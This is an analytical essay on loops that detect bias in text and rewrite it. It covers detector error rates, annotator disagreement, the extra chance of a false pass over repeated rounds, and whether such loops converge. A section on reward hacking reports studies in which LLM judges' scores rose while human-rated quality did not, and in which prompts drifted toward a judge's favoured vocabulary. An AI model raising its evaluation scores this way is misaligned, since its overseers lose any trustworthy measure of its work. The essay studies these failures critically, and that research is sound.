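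F1 can also make a useless detector look respectable. *LLM BiasScope* (2026), which describes a platform for comparing bias in the output of language models, reports an F1 of 0.717 for a toxicity classifier on BABE, with 100% recall and 55.9% precision. The share of biased sentences in the test set is also 55.9%, so the classifier must have flagged practically every sentence.

Counts are more informative, so the table below applies published precision and recall to the test set's 559 biased and 441 neutral sentences. The figures for the first two detectors come from *Explaining News Bias Detection* (Ghosh, 2025), and those for the other two come from *MABPD* (Joshi, Dhyani and colleagues, 2026). DA-RoBERTa was trained on the Wiki Neutrality Corpus and then on BABE. MABPD gives one language model several roles, which examine a sentence separately and then debate it.

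| Detector | Neutral sentences flagged | Biased sentences passed | Share of passed sentences that are biased |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| bias-detector | 37 (8%) | 111 (20%) | 22% |
| DA-RoBERTa | 12 (3%) | 165 (30%) | 28% |
| MABPD (Llama 3.3 70B) | 62 (14%) | 103 (18%) | 21% |
| Single prompt (Qwen-3.5 122B) | 27 (6%) | 168 (30%) | 29% |

(Ghosh gives false positive rates of 15.6% and 5.7% for the first two, but those divide the false positives by the number of sentences in a sample chosen for analysis, not by the number of neutral sentences.)

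On this test set, the experts judged 20% to 30% of the sentences that pass the detectors to be biased. More than half the test sentences are biased, a far higher share than in most news. None of these detectors uses the strongest language models of 2026, which might do better.

### Whose judgement the labels record

BABE's experts were master's students with at least six months' experience working on media bias. They followed detailed guidelines and met weekly for the first three weeks to discuss their decisions, but their agreement was still only moderate. Their Krippendorff's alpha was 0.40, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. If the experts used both labels about equally often, two of them would disagree on roughly 30% of sentences.

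The official label is the majority vote of five experts, so a 3–2 split counts the same as a unanimous vote. Pairs of experts disagree 30% of the time, which means the average expert must side with the majority between 80% and 85% of the time. The detectors in the table match the majority 81% to 85% of the time, about as often as the experts do. A detector that scored much higher would partly be learning this panel's habits.

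A different panel would have produced different labels. Crowdworkers had already labeled 1,700 of the sentences for *MBIC* (2021), the dataset behind Dbias. By majority vote, they called 60% of these sentences biased, while the experts called 44% biased. At least 272 sentences were therefore biased according to the crowdworkers but not the experts. The crowdworkers also marked more than twice as many words as biased (3,283 against 1,530) and agreed with each other less, with an alpha of 0.21. A loop whose detector was trained on their labels would rewrite many sentences that the experts would leave alone.

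Agreement can be higher. Three doctoral researchers who independently labeled 150 items for Joshi and colleagues had a Fleiss' kappa, a similar measure, of 0.66. But the panel was small, and all three had some background in language processing and media studies.

### Mistakes that follow a pattern

Detectors' mistakes cluster on certain kinds of text, and a loop will repeat those mistakes every time it runs on such text.

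One cluster involves mentions of social groups. With a plain prompt, the four language models that Miao and colleagues tested flagged 13% to 19% of neutral Dutch government sentences. Miao and colleagues say such models tend to apply a generic notion of fairness and flag too many sentences that merely mention a group. Research on toxicity classifiers may explain why. Dixon, Li and colleagues found in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (2018) that words such as "gay" were so common in abusive training comments that a classifier gave high toxicity scores to harmless sentences containing them.

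Dialect causes a similar problem. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2019), Sap, Card and colleagues found that classifiers trained on popular hate-speech datasets were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in African American English. If a loop uses a detector like this, the rewriter can lower the score by deleting the name of the group or turning the dialect into standard English. Tests on BABE would not reveal a dialect problem, because its sentences come from edited news. The risk is greater for loops that use a toxicity score, as STARDTOX does.

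Factual reports of unpleasant events are another source of false positives. Joshi and colleagues found that their system's false positives were mostly neutral reports of partisan politics, disasters and crime, in which the strong words described the event itself. They also ran the system on a dataset made for spotting extremely partisan news. Its precision and recall there imply that it flagged about a third of the articles that were not extremely partisan.

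Ghosh used SHAP to estimate how much each word raised or lowered the models' scores. The most influential words for bias-detector included "boasted", "bloated", "dubious" and "antisemitic". "Antisemitic" also ranked near the top for DA-RoBERTa. A rewriter that removed this word from a report about an antisemitic attack to get an "unbiased" verdict would remove the main fact. Ghosh also found that individual words had a larger average effect on bias-detector's score in its false positives than in its correct flags. The sample had only 37 false positives, but the result gives some reason to doubt that larger word effects make a flag more likely to be right.

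Detectors' misses cluster too, on framing and omission. Spinde and colleagues restricted the BABE dataset to bias by word choice, and Fahs and colleagues point out that a detector that reads one sentence at a time cannot capture omission. When Fahs and colleagues ran their BABE-trained models on articles that Fan and colleagues had annotated for both lexical and informational bias, the best model's macro-F1 fell from 0.85 to 0.70 and the worst model's from 0.75 to 0.54. They warn against attributing the whole drop to informational bias, because the two datasets also cover different events and they had to convert marked passages into sentence labels.

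Joshi and colleagues sorted 100 of their system's misses by hand and attributed 46% to omission, 32% to the choice of sources and 22% to subtle framing. There are reasons to doubt these percentages. BABE's annotators labelled word choice in single sentences, so it is unclear how they could have known what an article left out. Some of the misses attributed to omission may be sentences in which Joshi and colleagues could not find the bias either. Their example of subtle framing is also fairly overt, since it calls the idea of changing one's biological sex "of course, nonsense".

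### Can a fixed list of biases define neutrality?

A detector usually looks for bias using a list of categories. Miao and colleagues reject this approach in the first line of their paper: "Presupposing the boundaries of bias is itself a form of bias." They argue that official language changes faster than annotation schemes. Contempt for people who struggle with computers, or for people who depend on care, may appear in documents before anybody has created a category for it. A detector with a closed list then treats the sentence as clean by default.

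Their test with missing jurors suggests that this drawback is real but limited. The system missed about 20% of the biased sentences in a category that had no juror, and about 12% when it could create a temporary juror.

There is also a good case for a list, because a loop needs a standard that stays the same between rounds and users need to be able to look up what the detector checked. Before running any tests, Joshi and colleagues fixed their categories, a lexicon of 793 loaded terms, and a list of 234 scientific, legal and other terms that the system must not count as loaded. Anyone who disagrees with an entry can point to it. Even Miao and colleagues let their system discover new groups but not new standards, because the same judge decides every case using the same written definition.

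*BIASSCOPE* (Lai, Ou and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a program could find the missing entries itself, though for a different kind of bias, the irrelevant preferences of LLM judges. The program began with seven known preferences, such as favoring long answers, and found between 14 and 48 more for each model it examined. To confirm a candidate, it rewrote wrong answers to include the suspected feature and checked whether the judge made more mistakes. The discovered preferences raised the judges' error rates by 6.9 percentage points on average. When an LLM judge is used as a detector, its verdict may therefore depend on features nobody has listed.

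But the check works only because the test questions have correct answers. Neutrality has none to check against, so when a program finds a new pattern in prose, people still have to decide whether it is bias. Automatic discovery can add to a list of biases but can't show that the list is complete. An "unbiased" verdict can therefore mean at most that the detector found none of the kinds of bias on its list.

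### What a pass is worth when bias is rare

The figures for BABE come from text that is more than half biased. For ordinary text, the arithmetic changes a lot. Raza and colleagues give their Dbias detector a precision of 0.76 and a recall of 0.74, and about 59% of their examples carry the label "biased". These numbers fix the false positive rate:

1. In 1,000 such examples, 590 are biased and 410 are neutral.
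2. The detector flags 0.74 × 590 = 437 of the biased ones.
3. A precision of 0.76 means that these 437 make up 76% of all flags, so there are 575 flags in total.
4. The other 138 flags fall on neutral examples, and 138 out of 410 is about a third.

If only 100 sentences in 1,000 are biased, the detector flags 74 of them and about 300 of the 900 neutral ones. The rewriter then receives about 374 sentences, of which only about one in five is biased.

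The other 626 sentences pass, and 26 of them, or about 4%, are biased. That share is low partly because only 10% of the sentences were biased to begin with. With bias-detector's error rates from the table above, about 80 of 156 flags would be correct, and 2.4% of the passed sentences would be biased.

These results depend most on the assumption that the error rates stay the same on new text. Neutral sentences about gardening are probably easier to recognise than neutral sentences about abortion or gun control, so the detector might flag fewer of them. The calculation also assumes that the test set had the same share of biased examples as the whole dataset. If the share was 45%, which other figures in the paper imply for a related test, the false positive rate would be about 19%, and 74 of roughly 246 flags would be correct.

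Raza and colleagues describe MBIC as 17,000 annotated sentences, but Spinde and colleagues put it at 1,700, each labelled by ten crowdworkers. The 17,000 are therefore probably individual judgements, which would explain why the data includes each annotator's age and education. If Raza and colleagues split the judgements at random, many sentences would have appeared in both the training and the test data, and the detector's error rates on unfamiliar sentences could be higher than reported.

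A verdict on a whole article is weaker still, because the detector has to be right about every sentence. If an article has four biased sentences and the detector catches each with a probability of 0.8, independently, it catches all four only 41% of the time. Even if the rewriter fixed every sentence the detector caught, 59% of such articles would still contain at least one biased sentence after the detector had passed every sentence.

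### How repeated attempts weaken a pass

So far the detector has checked each sentence once. Suppose now that a rewriter never removes the bias, but produces a different version in each round, and that the detector's verdicts on these versions are independent. If the detector passes a biased sentence with probability $m$, the chance that at least one of $n$ versions passes is

$$1 - (1 - m)^n$$

With a recall of 0.74, the detector's miss rate $m$ is 0.26, and the chance that it passes a biased sentence at least once in five rounds is $1 - 0.74^5$, or about 78%. The loop is therefore about three times as likely as a single check to label a biased sentence unbiased.

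| Rounds | Recall 0.74 | Recall 0.80 | Recall 0.95 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 26% | 20% | 5% |
| 3 | 59% | 49% | 14% |
| 5 | 78% | 67% | 23% |
| 10 | 95% | 89% | 40% |

The same arithmetic applies to a program that writes five candidates at once and accepts any that passes, as Dbias can.

Real rewriters do remove bias some of the time. Suppose each new version has a probability $r$ of being clean, and the detector passes clean versions two thirds of the time (the Dbias figure) and biased ones 26% of the time. If $r$ is 0.5, about 28% of the versions that pass are still biased. If $r$ is 0.2, about 61% are. For a given $r$, these percentages are the same in round 1 and round 5. But the sentences still in the loop at round 5 tend to be ones with a low $r$, which the rewriter rarely fixes, so a version that passes late is more likely to still be biased than one that passes early.

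### What happens when rounds are not independent

Verdicts on successive versions of a sentence are unlikely to be independent, since the versions share most of their words and the detector stays the same. The true figure can therefore be higher or lower than 78%.

The chance that a biased sentence passes within five rounds falls if some sentences are easy for the detector and others are hard. Suppose half of all biased sentences pass 50% of the time and the other half only 2% of the time. The average pass rate per round is still 26%, but the chance of a pass within five rounds drops to 53%. In the extreme case, the detector always passes 26% of biased sentences and never passes the rest, so the figure stays at 26% however many rounds are run. More generally, any variation of this kind lowers the figure, because $(1-m)^n$ is a convex function of $m$. The lower figure is not entirely good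 news, because the sentences that always pass contain a kind of bias that the detector cannot detect in any number of rounds.

The figure rises if the rewriter uses the detector's score or marked words to change whatever the detector flagged. If a still-biased version's chance of passing rises from 26% in round 1 to 35%, 45%, 55% and 65% in later rounds, the chance that one passes within five rounds is 96%. These percentages are invented, but a rise is plausible because unfamiliar wording can sharply lower a trained detector's accuracy, as it did for BERTje in the tests on Dutch government sentences.

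So the real figure for a loop could be higher or lower than 78%. Finding it would mean collecting rewrites that people judge still biased and counting how many the detector passes in each round.

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) explains when this sort of selection does harm. A detector that scored every text 0.1 too low would still rank them correctly, so the text with the lowest score would still be the least biased. Selection does harm when the errors favour some texts over others. Suppose one rewrite in 100 fools the detector completely. A program that makes one attempt has a 1% chance of producing such a rewrite, while one that picks the best of 50 has about a 40% chance of having at least one among its candidates. With more attempts, even rarer errors become likely to turn up. Selection can still only return something that the rewriter would have written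 anyway, whereas feedback changes what the rewriter writes and so isn't limited in this way.

### When scores rise and the text does not improve

Researchers call this failure *reward hacking*, which means that a system raises its score by exploiting mistakes in the scoring rather than by doing the task better. *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) showed that it can happen without any training, using a loop that edited essays. The models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, are now several generations old, but the design is very close to a detect-and-rewrite loop.

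The researchers started with 23 personal essays for college applications. One copy of a model, the judge, scored each essay from 1 to 10 on grammar, depth, detail and style, gave it an overall score and suggested improvements. Another copy of the same model, the author, rewrote the essay using this feedback. Each essay went through five rounds. The researchers varied how many earlier rounds each copy could see (one or three), which gave four settings and 92 sequences of essays per model.

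For comparison, the researchers hired 23 annotators with a background in the humanities, who used the same scoring guide. Three annotators graded each version, and no annotator saw two versions from the same sequence. The researchers also ran an "offline" judge, the same model with the same instructions but no record of earlier rounds.

With GPT-3.5, the judge in the loop and the human graders gave the original essays similar scores. The judge's scores then rose well above the humans' and stayed high, while the humans' scores fell in the final round. Grammar was the only item on which both sets of scores kept rising. On the other items, the humans' scores either stopped improving after the first rewrite or fell towards the end.

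Two conditions made the gap worse:

- **Shared history.** The gap was clear when the judge and the author could see the same number of earlier rounds, and wider when both saw three than when both saw one. When they saw different numbers, the gap was no longer statistically significant.
- **A weaker model.** GPT-4's judge also gave higher scores than people did, but the two sets of scores did not move in opposite directions, and the human scores rose in later rounds.

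The offline judge's scores stayed close to the human scores. It was the same model, so using a language model as a judge cannot alone explain the inflated scores. Pan and colleagues suggest that when both copies see the same history, they drift towards the same misreading of the scoring guide. This may be right, but oddly, a judge that saw three rounds, paired with an author that saw one, did better than a judge and author that each saw one. With 23 essays per setting, some of these differences could be noise.

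The lesson for a bias loop is to show the detector only the current text. A small classifier works this way automatically, and so do the evaluators in STARDTOX. This doesn't remove the selection problem, because the rewriter can still find blind spots in a detector with no memory.

Later work has found similar failures in other settings. Wahi describes a program that revised the instructions for a language model that reviewed material for defects. One revision raised the share of explanations that an LLM judge approved from 23.1% to 80.0% by adopting vocabulary that the judge tended to approve, but the model's precision in identifying defects did not change. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) shows that tuning the judge can go wrong in the same way. Its judge exactly matched human labels 80% of the time on the 15 directories of code used to tune it, but only 51.9% of the time on the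 full set of 54 repositories.

*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) gives the clearest measurements, though it studied training on school math problems rather than editing. The same model, Gemma-3-12B, wrote the answers and judged them without seeing the correct solutions. In three of five training runs, the judge's approval rate rose by 16 to 21 percentage points while the share of correct answers stayed about the same. In those runs, the share of wrong answers the judge accepted rose from 54% to between 75% and 82%. The other two runs showed no such effect.

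In that paper, a different judge model accepted more than 60% of the wrong answers when it read them first, but only about 1% or less when it had to commit to its own solution before reading them. This remedy seems hard to apply to neutrality, because there is no single correct rewrite for a judge to work out in advance.

None of these experiments tried to remove bias from prose. The closest evidence comes from STARDTOX, where the bias score on ambiguous questions improved in the second round as the answers became less accurate.

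### AutoJourn, where one detector starts the rewriting and grades it

*AutoJourn* (Ghosh, Mosharafa and Groh, 2026) describes a system that turns social media discussions into news articles and then rewrites them to remove bias. GPT-4o writes the article. A bias detector gives each sentence a bias probability, and a rewriter based on BART or T5, two older language models, replaces the flagged sentences. If the rewriter "fails to sufficiently neutralise a sentence", a GPT model tries again. The paper does not say how the system judges that a rewrite has failed, but it probably uses the detector.

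Ghosh and colleagues measured success as the relative fall in the detector's own bias probability. The fall was 82.1% for T5, 84.7% for BART, and 91.5% for BART with the GPT model as a fallback. They conclude that the system "reliably detects and reduces bias in generated news articles".

The figures show that the rewrites lower the detector's bias probability, but not how much the bias itself fell, because the evaluation included no human ratings of bias. If a rewriter replaces a loaded word that the detector flags with one it misses, the probability falls just as it would after a real correction. An average also doesn't show how many sentences failed. A reduction of 84.7% could mean that every sentence kept about 15% of its original probability, or that most fell almost to zero and about one in seven did not change.

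The score rose from 84.7% to 91.5%, but an increase was almost guaranteed if the detector chose which sentences got a second attempt, because only the failures were tried again. If one sentence in seven was unchanged, the fallback would need to get about 44% of those sentences past the detector to reach 91.5%. The score would be the same whether the fallback removed the bias or produced biased wording that the detector misses.

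The paper's sample report also gives reason to doubt that the original sentences were biased. One sentence says that relations between the US and China will require "a careful blend of diplomacy, economic foresight, and adaptive strategies". The detector gives it a bias probability of 0.67, and a second classifier assigns it to the category "nationality" with a score of 1.00. The rewriter deletes "careful" and lowercases "US-China". In another sentence, it changes "a poignant example of the complexities" to "illustrates the complexities". This improves the prose but hardly corrects political bias. When the detector flags a harmless sentence and the rewriter lowers its score, the reduction counts as a success.

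The test set combined held-out sentences from the Wiki Neutrality Corpus with a few from BABE and from the system's own articles. The detector was trained on BABE, and the paper does not report whether its training data included the BABE test sentences. A held-out detector would have given a fairer evaluation of all the test sentences.

### A method that trains a new classifier after each removal

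Changing the detector between rounds might help. Iterative nullspace projection, introduced in *Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020), does this to remove information such as gender from the embeddings of words or texts.

The method first trains a linear classifier to predict the unwanted property from the embedding $x$. A linear classifier computes a weighted sum, $w \cdot x$, and decides according to whether the result is above a threshold. The method then removes from every embedding the part that lies along $w$:

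$$x' = x - \frac{w \cdot x}{w \cdot w}\, w$$

Multiplying both sides by $w$ gives $w \cdot x' = 0$. This classifier now gives every embedding the same score, so it cannot tell them apart. But another direction may still encode the property, so the method trains a new classifier on the altered embeddings, removes its direction too, and repeats. It stops when a newly trained classifier does no better than guessing the most common answer.

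Nullspace projection applies a much tougher test than a detect-and-rewrite loop usually does. It trains a new classifier each round on whatever evidence is left, while the loop reruns the same detector, so the rewriter only has to get past that one. The removals in nullspace projection also accumulate, so an earlier classifier can't start working again in a later round. A rewriter, however, can put back in round 3 a word that it took out in round 1.

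But the guarantee covers only linear classifiers on those embeddings. Suppose the embeddings of neutral sentences form a cluster and those of biased sentences form a ring around it. A linear classifier fails because no straight line separates the two groups, but a program that measures distance from the centre can separate them perfectly. Ravfogel and colleagues found that nonlinear classifiers could still recover gender after the projection.

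People who read an article are even less like a linear classifier. They see words rather than embeddings, combine those words with what they know about the subject, and may notice that a source is missing. Prose also has no operation like the subtraction above. An editor can delete "crushed" from a sentence about the police, but cannot subtract a "bias" direction from the sentence and leave everything else unchanged.

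After each round of rewriting, a loop's developers could train a new classifier to distinguish the rewritten texts from texts that were neutral from the start. If it succeeded, the rewrites would still differ from the neutral texts, though the difference might be leftover bias or only the rewriter's style. If it failed, that would be better evidence that the bias was gone than another "unbiased" verdict from the old detector, but only for the differences that this kind of classifier can learn.

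## Does the loop always stop, and where does the text end up?

A loop that repeats until the detector finds no bias may never stop, because the rewriter may never produce a text that the detector passes. This is why the loop has an iteration cap.

If the detector and the rewriter are deterministic, the same text always gets the same verdict and the same rewrite. If texts also have a maximum length, only finitely many are possible, so a loop whose text never passes the detector must eventually produce a text it has produced before. From then on it repeats forever, either at a fixed point, which is a text that the rewriter returns unchanged, or in a cycle of two or more texts. Language models usually add some randomness, so returning to an earlier text no longer guarantees endless repetition, but the loop can also keep running without settling into either pattern.

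### Four causes of a loop that never ends

**Some flagged words have to stay.** Suppose an article reports that the mayor called a plan "a disgraceful giveaway". The detector flags "disgraceful", but the rewriter has instructions to preserve quotations, so it returns the sentence unchanged and the detector flags it again. If the rewriter changes the mayor's words instead, the loop ends with a false quotation. Names and legal terms can also contain flagged words that have to stay, such as "Colored" in the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People, or "alien" in a report on US immigration law.

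**The loop can alternate between two wordings.** A detector might flag "pro-life group" as one side's label, and the rewriter might change it to "anti-abortion group". The detector then flags that as the other side's label, and the rewriter changes it back. In *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models*, Geng, Mohamed and colleagues (2026) observed this kind of alternation without a detector. When they had Qwen2.5-7B repeatedly rephrase "We begin with a prologue", it switched back and forth between "begin" and "start". Llama-3.1-8B alternated between "The story commences with a prologue" and "The narrative begins with a prologue".

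**Two detectors can conflict.** One detector might flag "Disability benefits were cut by 8%" for hiding the minister, and another, built to favour passive clauses, might flag the active version. No version of the sentence passes both. Something similar happens when language models repair programs that solve optimisation problems. *Harnessing LLMs with Direction-Scope Control for Combinatorial Solver Refinement* (2026) calls it "feasibility oscillation", and its example includes a revision that fixed the program on two test problems and broke it on another. In *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?*, Chand, Baca and Ferrara (2025) applied four debiasing techniques to ten models and found that reducing one kind of bias, such as gender bias, often increased another. They changed the models' behaviour and did not rewrite finished texts, so their result only suggests that a rewriting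 loop could have the same problem.

**The output varies at random.** A language model normally draws each word at random from the likely candidates. A setting called temperature controls how much this choice varies, and at temperature 0 the model picks the most likely word every time. An LLM detector above temperature 0 might pass "The council approved the plan by one vote" nine times out of ten and flag it once. The rewriter then edits a sentence that needed no change, and the detector has a new sentence to judge. Geng and colleagues found that random sampling delayed or prevented exact repetition over 50 rounds, so a program that stops when it sees a repeated text may run for a long time.

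### Longer texts are less likely to pass

Even a small error rate matters in a long text. Suppose an article has 40 sentences, all neutral, and the detector has an independent 5% chance of flagging each one. The chance that the whole article passes a round is

$$0.95^{40} \approx 0.13$$

or about 13%. For ten sentences it would be 60%, and for 100 it would be 0.6%. With the 2.5% rate that Miao and colleagues report for neutral Dutch government sentences, 40 sentences would pass 36% of the time. To give the article a 90% chance, the detector could flag only about 0.26% of neutral sentences.

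After the first check, the loop's behavior depends on why the detector flags neutral sentences. This table gives the chance that the loop has ended by a given check under three assumptions.

| Check | The verdict depends on the exact wording, and the rewriter changes only flagged sentences | Every sentence gets a new, independent verdict in each round | The detector flags the same sentences however the rewriter words them |
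| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 13% | 13% | 13% |
| 2 | 90% | 24% | 13% |
| 5 | Over 99.9% | 50% | 13% |

Under the assumption in the first column, length hardly matters, because sentences that have passed stay passed and most new wordings pass too. The middle column could describe a random detector, or a rewriter that rewrites the whole article each time. In that case, an article that was neutral from the start would need nearly eight checks on average to pass. The last column is the worst case, and it may be common. The previous section described detectors that flag neutral reports of crime and disasters because of the events themselves, which rewording can't change.

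### How loops get stuck in practice

A perfect detector would not solve the problem. In *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) used rules that a program can check without error, such as an exact word count together with phrases the text must keep. After each draft, the program listed every remaining violation, and the model had up to eight revisions to fix them. Nineteen models attempted three kinds of task, with 480 tasks of each kind. Average success ranged from 17.4% for Qwen3 1.7B, a very small model, to 99.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

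Depending on the kind of task, 79% to 90% of failed runs contained an exact copy of an earlier draft. Between 49% and 71% ended at a fixed point, with three identical drafts in a row, and another 8% to 14% ended in a cycle of two to four drafts. At those fixed points, the model had a complete and correct list of what was wrong and still returned the same text. On the word-count tasks, if every draft up to the fourth revision was a repeat, the odds of later success were about a twentieth of those for a run with no repeats, after adjusting for how much each run still had to fix.

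The strongest models almost always finished, so getting stuck may be a minor problem for them when a solution exists. Jiang and colleagues derived their tasks from texts people had written, so the requirements could be met. A bias loop may not have a solution. For example, the detector may reject every honest rewrite of the mayor's quotation.

The closest match to "repeat until the detector finds nothing" comes from programming. In *If It's Not Buggy, Don't Fix It*, Wang-Lin, Isopoussu and Mahon (2026) took 40 programs, some correct and some not, for each of 20 competition problems. They asked a model to find and fix the most important bug, if there was one, and then gave it the new program with no record of earlier rounds. They used Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Qwen2.5-7B, both small and old by the standards of late 2026.

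The models regularly found bugs in correct programs. In runs that started from a correct program at temperature 0, Gemini broke a correct program in 29.3% of rounds and repaired a broken one in 6.2%. If those rates stayed constant, the share of correct programs would settle at 0.062 / (0.062 + 0.293), or about 17%, whatever it had been at the start. (Many runs reached a fixed point or a cycle first, so this is only a rough guide.)

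In one cycle, Gemini removed a "+ 1" from a line that calculates a length, then put it back in the next round. Both times, its explanation was an argument against the version it had just produced. Some cycles alternated between a correct program and an incorrect one, so whether the final program was correct depended on the round in which the loop stopped.

Wang-Lin and colleagues also found that the model fell into cycles much more often when it replaced only a few lines at a time than when it rewrote the whole file, and the cycles were longer. They suggest that a full rewrite keeps the logic consistent, whereas a local change may need another change to compensate for it. The small edits also did more damage, with the 29.3% rate given above compared with 16.5% for whole-file rewrites. If prose behaves the same way, a rewriter that changes only the marked words would be more likely to fall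 into cycles, and to spoil a sentence that was fine, than one that rewrites the paragraph.

Some runs reached a fixed point because the model reported no bugs. In others, the model described a bug but then replaced the faulty lines with identical ones, or tried to replace lines that were not in the program. A bias loop that stops when the text stops changing would treat all of these as success.

The tendency to find faults also seems to come partly from the model itself. Wang-Lin and colleagues found a direction in Qwen's activations that separated programs it classified as buggy from those it classified as clean. When they pushed the activations away from "buggy", Qwen stopped editing, so it broke no correct programs but also fixed no incorrect ones.

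### What would guarantee convergence?

One sufficient condition is that each round of rewriting is a *contraction*, which is a function that brings any two inputs closer together by at least a fixed proportion. If $f$ is one round of rewriting and $d$ measures the distance between texts, there must be a number $q$ below 1 such that, for all texts $x$ and $y$,

$$d(f(x), f(y)) \le q \cdot d(x, y)$$

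By Banach's fixed-point theorem, repeating a contraction leads to the same fixed point wherever it starts, given a suitable measure of distance. For example, halving a number and adding 1 is a contraction. Starting from 10, it gives 6, 4, 3, 2.5 and so on towards 2, and every other starting number also leads to 2.

A good rewriter can't be a contraction on all texts, because it should leave neutral texts unchanged. If $x$ and $y$ are different neutral texts, then $f(x) = x$ and $f(y) = y$, so the distance between them stays the same, whereas a contraction must shrink it. A single fixed point would also mean that every article ended up as the same article. At most, the rewriter could be a contraction among versions of one text.

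Language-model rewriting is not known to satisfy even that condition. In *Semantic Early-Stopping for Iterative LLM Agent Loops*, Shrivastava (2026) withdraws a claim from an earlier version of the project that a loop between a writer and a critic is a contraction, because nobody had proved that a suitable $q$ exists and because a model can return different outputs for the same input.

Shrivastava then ran the loop with Llama-3.1-8B for six rounds on 60 questions that require several facts to answer. The distance in meaning between successive drafts fell on average, but it fell at every step in only about 5% of runs. In a contraction it would shrink at every step in every run until it reached zero. Random variation could explain some of the exceptions, but the measurements give little support to the original claim. The paper proves only that the loop ends if the program has an unconditional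 cap.

The other condition is easier to meet, because the program can enforce it. Let $s$ be a score between 0 and 1 that the detector always gives the same text, and accept a rewrite only if

$$s_{\text{new}} \le s_{\text{old}} - \delta$$

for some fixed $\delta$ above zero. The score can't fall below 0, so the program can accept at most $s_0 / \delta$ rewrites, where $s_0$ is the score of the original. With a starting score of 0.95 and a $\delta$ of 0.05, that is 19. The text also can't return to an earlier version, because every earlier version has a higher score.

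The minimum amount matters because under a rule that accepts any improvement, like the one in Dbias, scores could run 0.95, 0.725, 0.6125 and so on, halving the distance to 0.5 each time without ever reaching it. The condition limits only accepted rewrites, so the program also needs to give up after some number of rejected ones. The score may still be 0.7 at that point, so requiring a minimum drop guarantees that the changes end but not that the final text passes.

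With two detectors, the program could accept a rewrite only if it lowers the sum of their scores. In the disability benefits example, the program would then reject a rewrite that lowers one score by 0.4 and raises the other by 0.4, and would keep the original sentence.

### GPT-5.5 revising 50 abstracts

Rewriting often settles down, though nothing guarantees that it will. In *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?*, Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5 revise the abstracts of 50 machine-learning papers for ten rounds. They prompted it to improve clarity, coherence, conciseness and scientific style while preserving every claim and number. In each round, they gave it the paper's title and the current abstract, but no earlier versions.

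The change in each round, $\Delta_t$, was the edit distance between versions $V_t$ and $V_{t+1}$ divided by the length of the longer one. An abstract reached an *exact fixed point* when a round returned it unchanged ($V_{t+1} = V_t$). It reached an *approximate fixed point* when two consecutive rounds each had a $\Delta_t$ below 0.02 and changed the word count by less than 3%.

| | Temperature 0 | Default temperature |
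| --- | --- | --- |
| Reached an approximate fixed point | 100% | 100% |
| Mean rounds to reach it | 1.38 | 2.42 |
| Reached an exact fixed point | 100% | 94% |
| Mean rounds to reach it | 2.60 | 4.66 |
| Unchanged in the final round | 92% | 56% |

At the default temperature, a simple curve fits the average change in each round very closely ($R^2$ = 0.990):

$$\Delta_t \approx 0.0585\, e^{-0.923t} + 0.0070$$

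According to the curve, the first round changes about 6.6% of the text, the second about 3.0% and the third about 1.6%. The rate of change falls toward a floor of 0.7%, and each round closes about 60% of the remaining gap. The floor consists of small edits to punctuation, hyphens and phrasing that continue for as long as the loop runs.

The last row of the table shows that abstracts can reach an exact fixed point and then start changing again, so one unchanged round is weak evidence that a text has stopped changing. At the default temperature, 94% of the abstracts came back unchanged at least once, but only 56% came back unchanged in the last round. Four abstracts also started changing again at temperature 0, so even at that setting GPT-5.5 did not always give the same output for the same input.

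Wu and colleagues tested general polishing, and reaching a fixed point under polishing doesn't show whether a text is biased. "Police crushed a mob after midnight" is short, clear and grammatical. A model told to improve clarity and preserve every claim could return it unchanged for ten rounds, and a bias detector would flag it every time. Reaching a fixed point depends on the rewriter and its prompt, not on the detector, which determines whether the text passes.

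The prompt also helped the text settle, because it told GPT-5.5 to keep any sentence that was already optimal and to avoid unnecessary paraphrasing. When a prompt always demands new wording, the text can cycle instead. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, asked models to paraphrase texts 15 times in a row and found that each version tended to resemble the one from two rounds earlier. For GPT-4o, versions two rounds apart differed by only 19% on average. The two-step pattern persisted at higher temperatures, with changing prompts, and when four models took turns. When the prompt required each paraphrase to differ from the previous version as well as the current one, the cycle grew to three steps.

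Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern in polishing, where versions two rounds apart differed by 14%. A low difference alone doesn't prove a cycle, since a text that had stopped changing would have a difference of zero. But the models kept changing the text, whereas GPT-5.5 almost stopped.

A bias loop calls its rewriter only after the detector flags something, usually with an instruction to change the flagged text. When the flag is a false positive that no rewording removes, the loop is closer to repeated paraphrasing than to careful polishing, so cycles are a real possibility.

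In *On the Convergence of Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models*, Liu, Mao and colleagues (2025) repeatedly told a model with 7 billion parameters to make its answers unbiased or less toxic, without pointing to specific problems. On multiple-choice questions about social bias, performance peaked in the first of five rounds and stayed at that level. Toxicity in generated text levelled off within about six rounds on average. Most of STARDTOX's reduction in toxicity came in the first round.

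Levelling off in an experiment does not guarantee convergence, although Liu and colleagues conclude that self-correction "offers convergence guarantees across a variety of tasks". An average can also stay flat while individual texts keep changing, if as many get worse as get better. When Liu and colleagues told the model to be toxic instead, a measure of toxicity in its internal activations settled at a high level. Repetition seems to move a model towards whatever the prompt asks for, so levelling off does not show that the result is good.

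### A loop that tests its output by running it

A program can check code for bias more directly than it can check prose, because it can run the code. In *Measuring and Mitigating Bias in Code Generated by Large Language Models*, Chen, Tang and Storer (2026) used GPT-4o, a 2024 model, to write functions that make decisions about people. Some predict from census data whether somebody earns more than $50,000 a year, and others assess credit risk or predict whether a defendant will reoffend.

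To test a function for sex bias, the program runs it on everyone in the dataset, then runs it again with only each person's recorded sex changed. The score is the percentage of people whose result changes. A function counts as biased if its score is above 10%, a threshold that Chen and colleagues chose themselves and acknowledge has no firm theoretical basis.

The loop works as follows:

1. A generator writes a function, and the program calculates its score.
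2. An auditor, which is a prompted language model, reads the function and the score and decides whether the function is biased. If it decides not, the loop ends.
3. Otherwise, the auditor gives its reasons, and a refiner rewrites the function.
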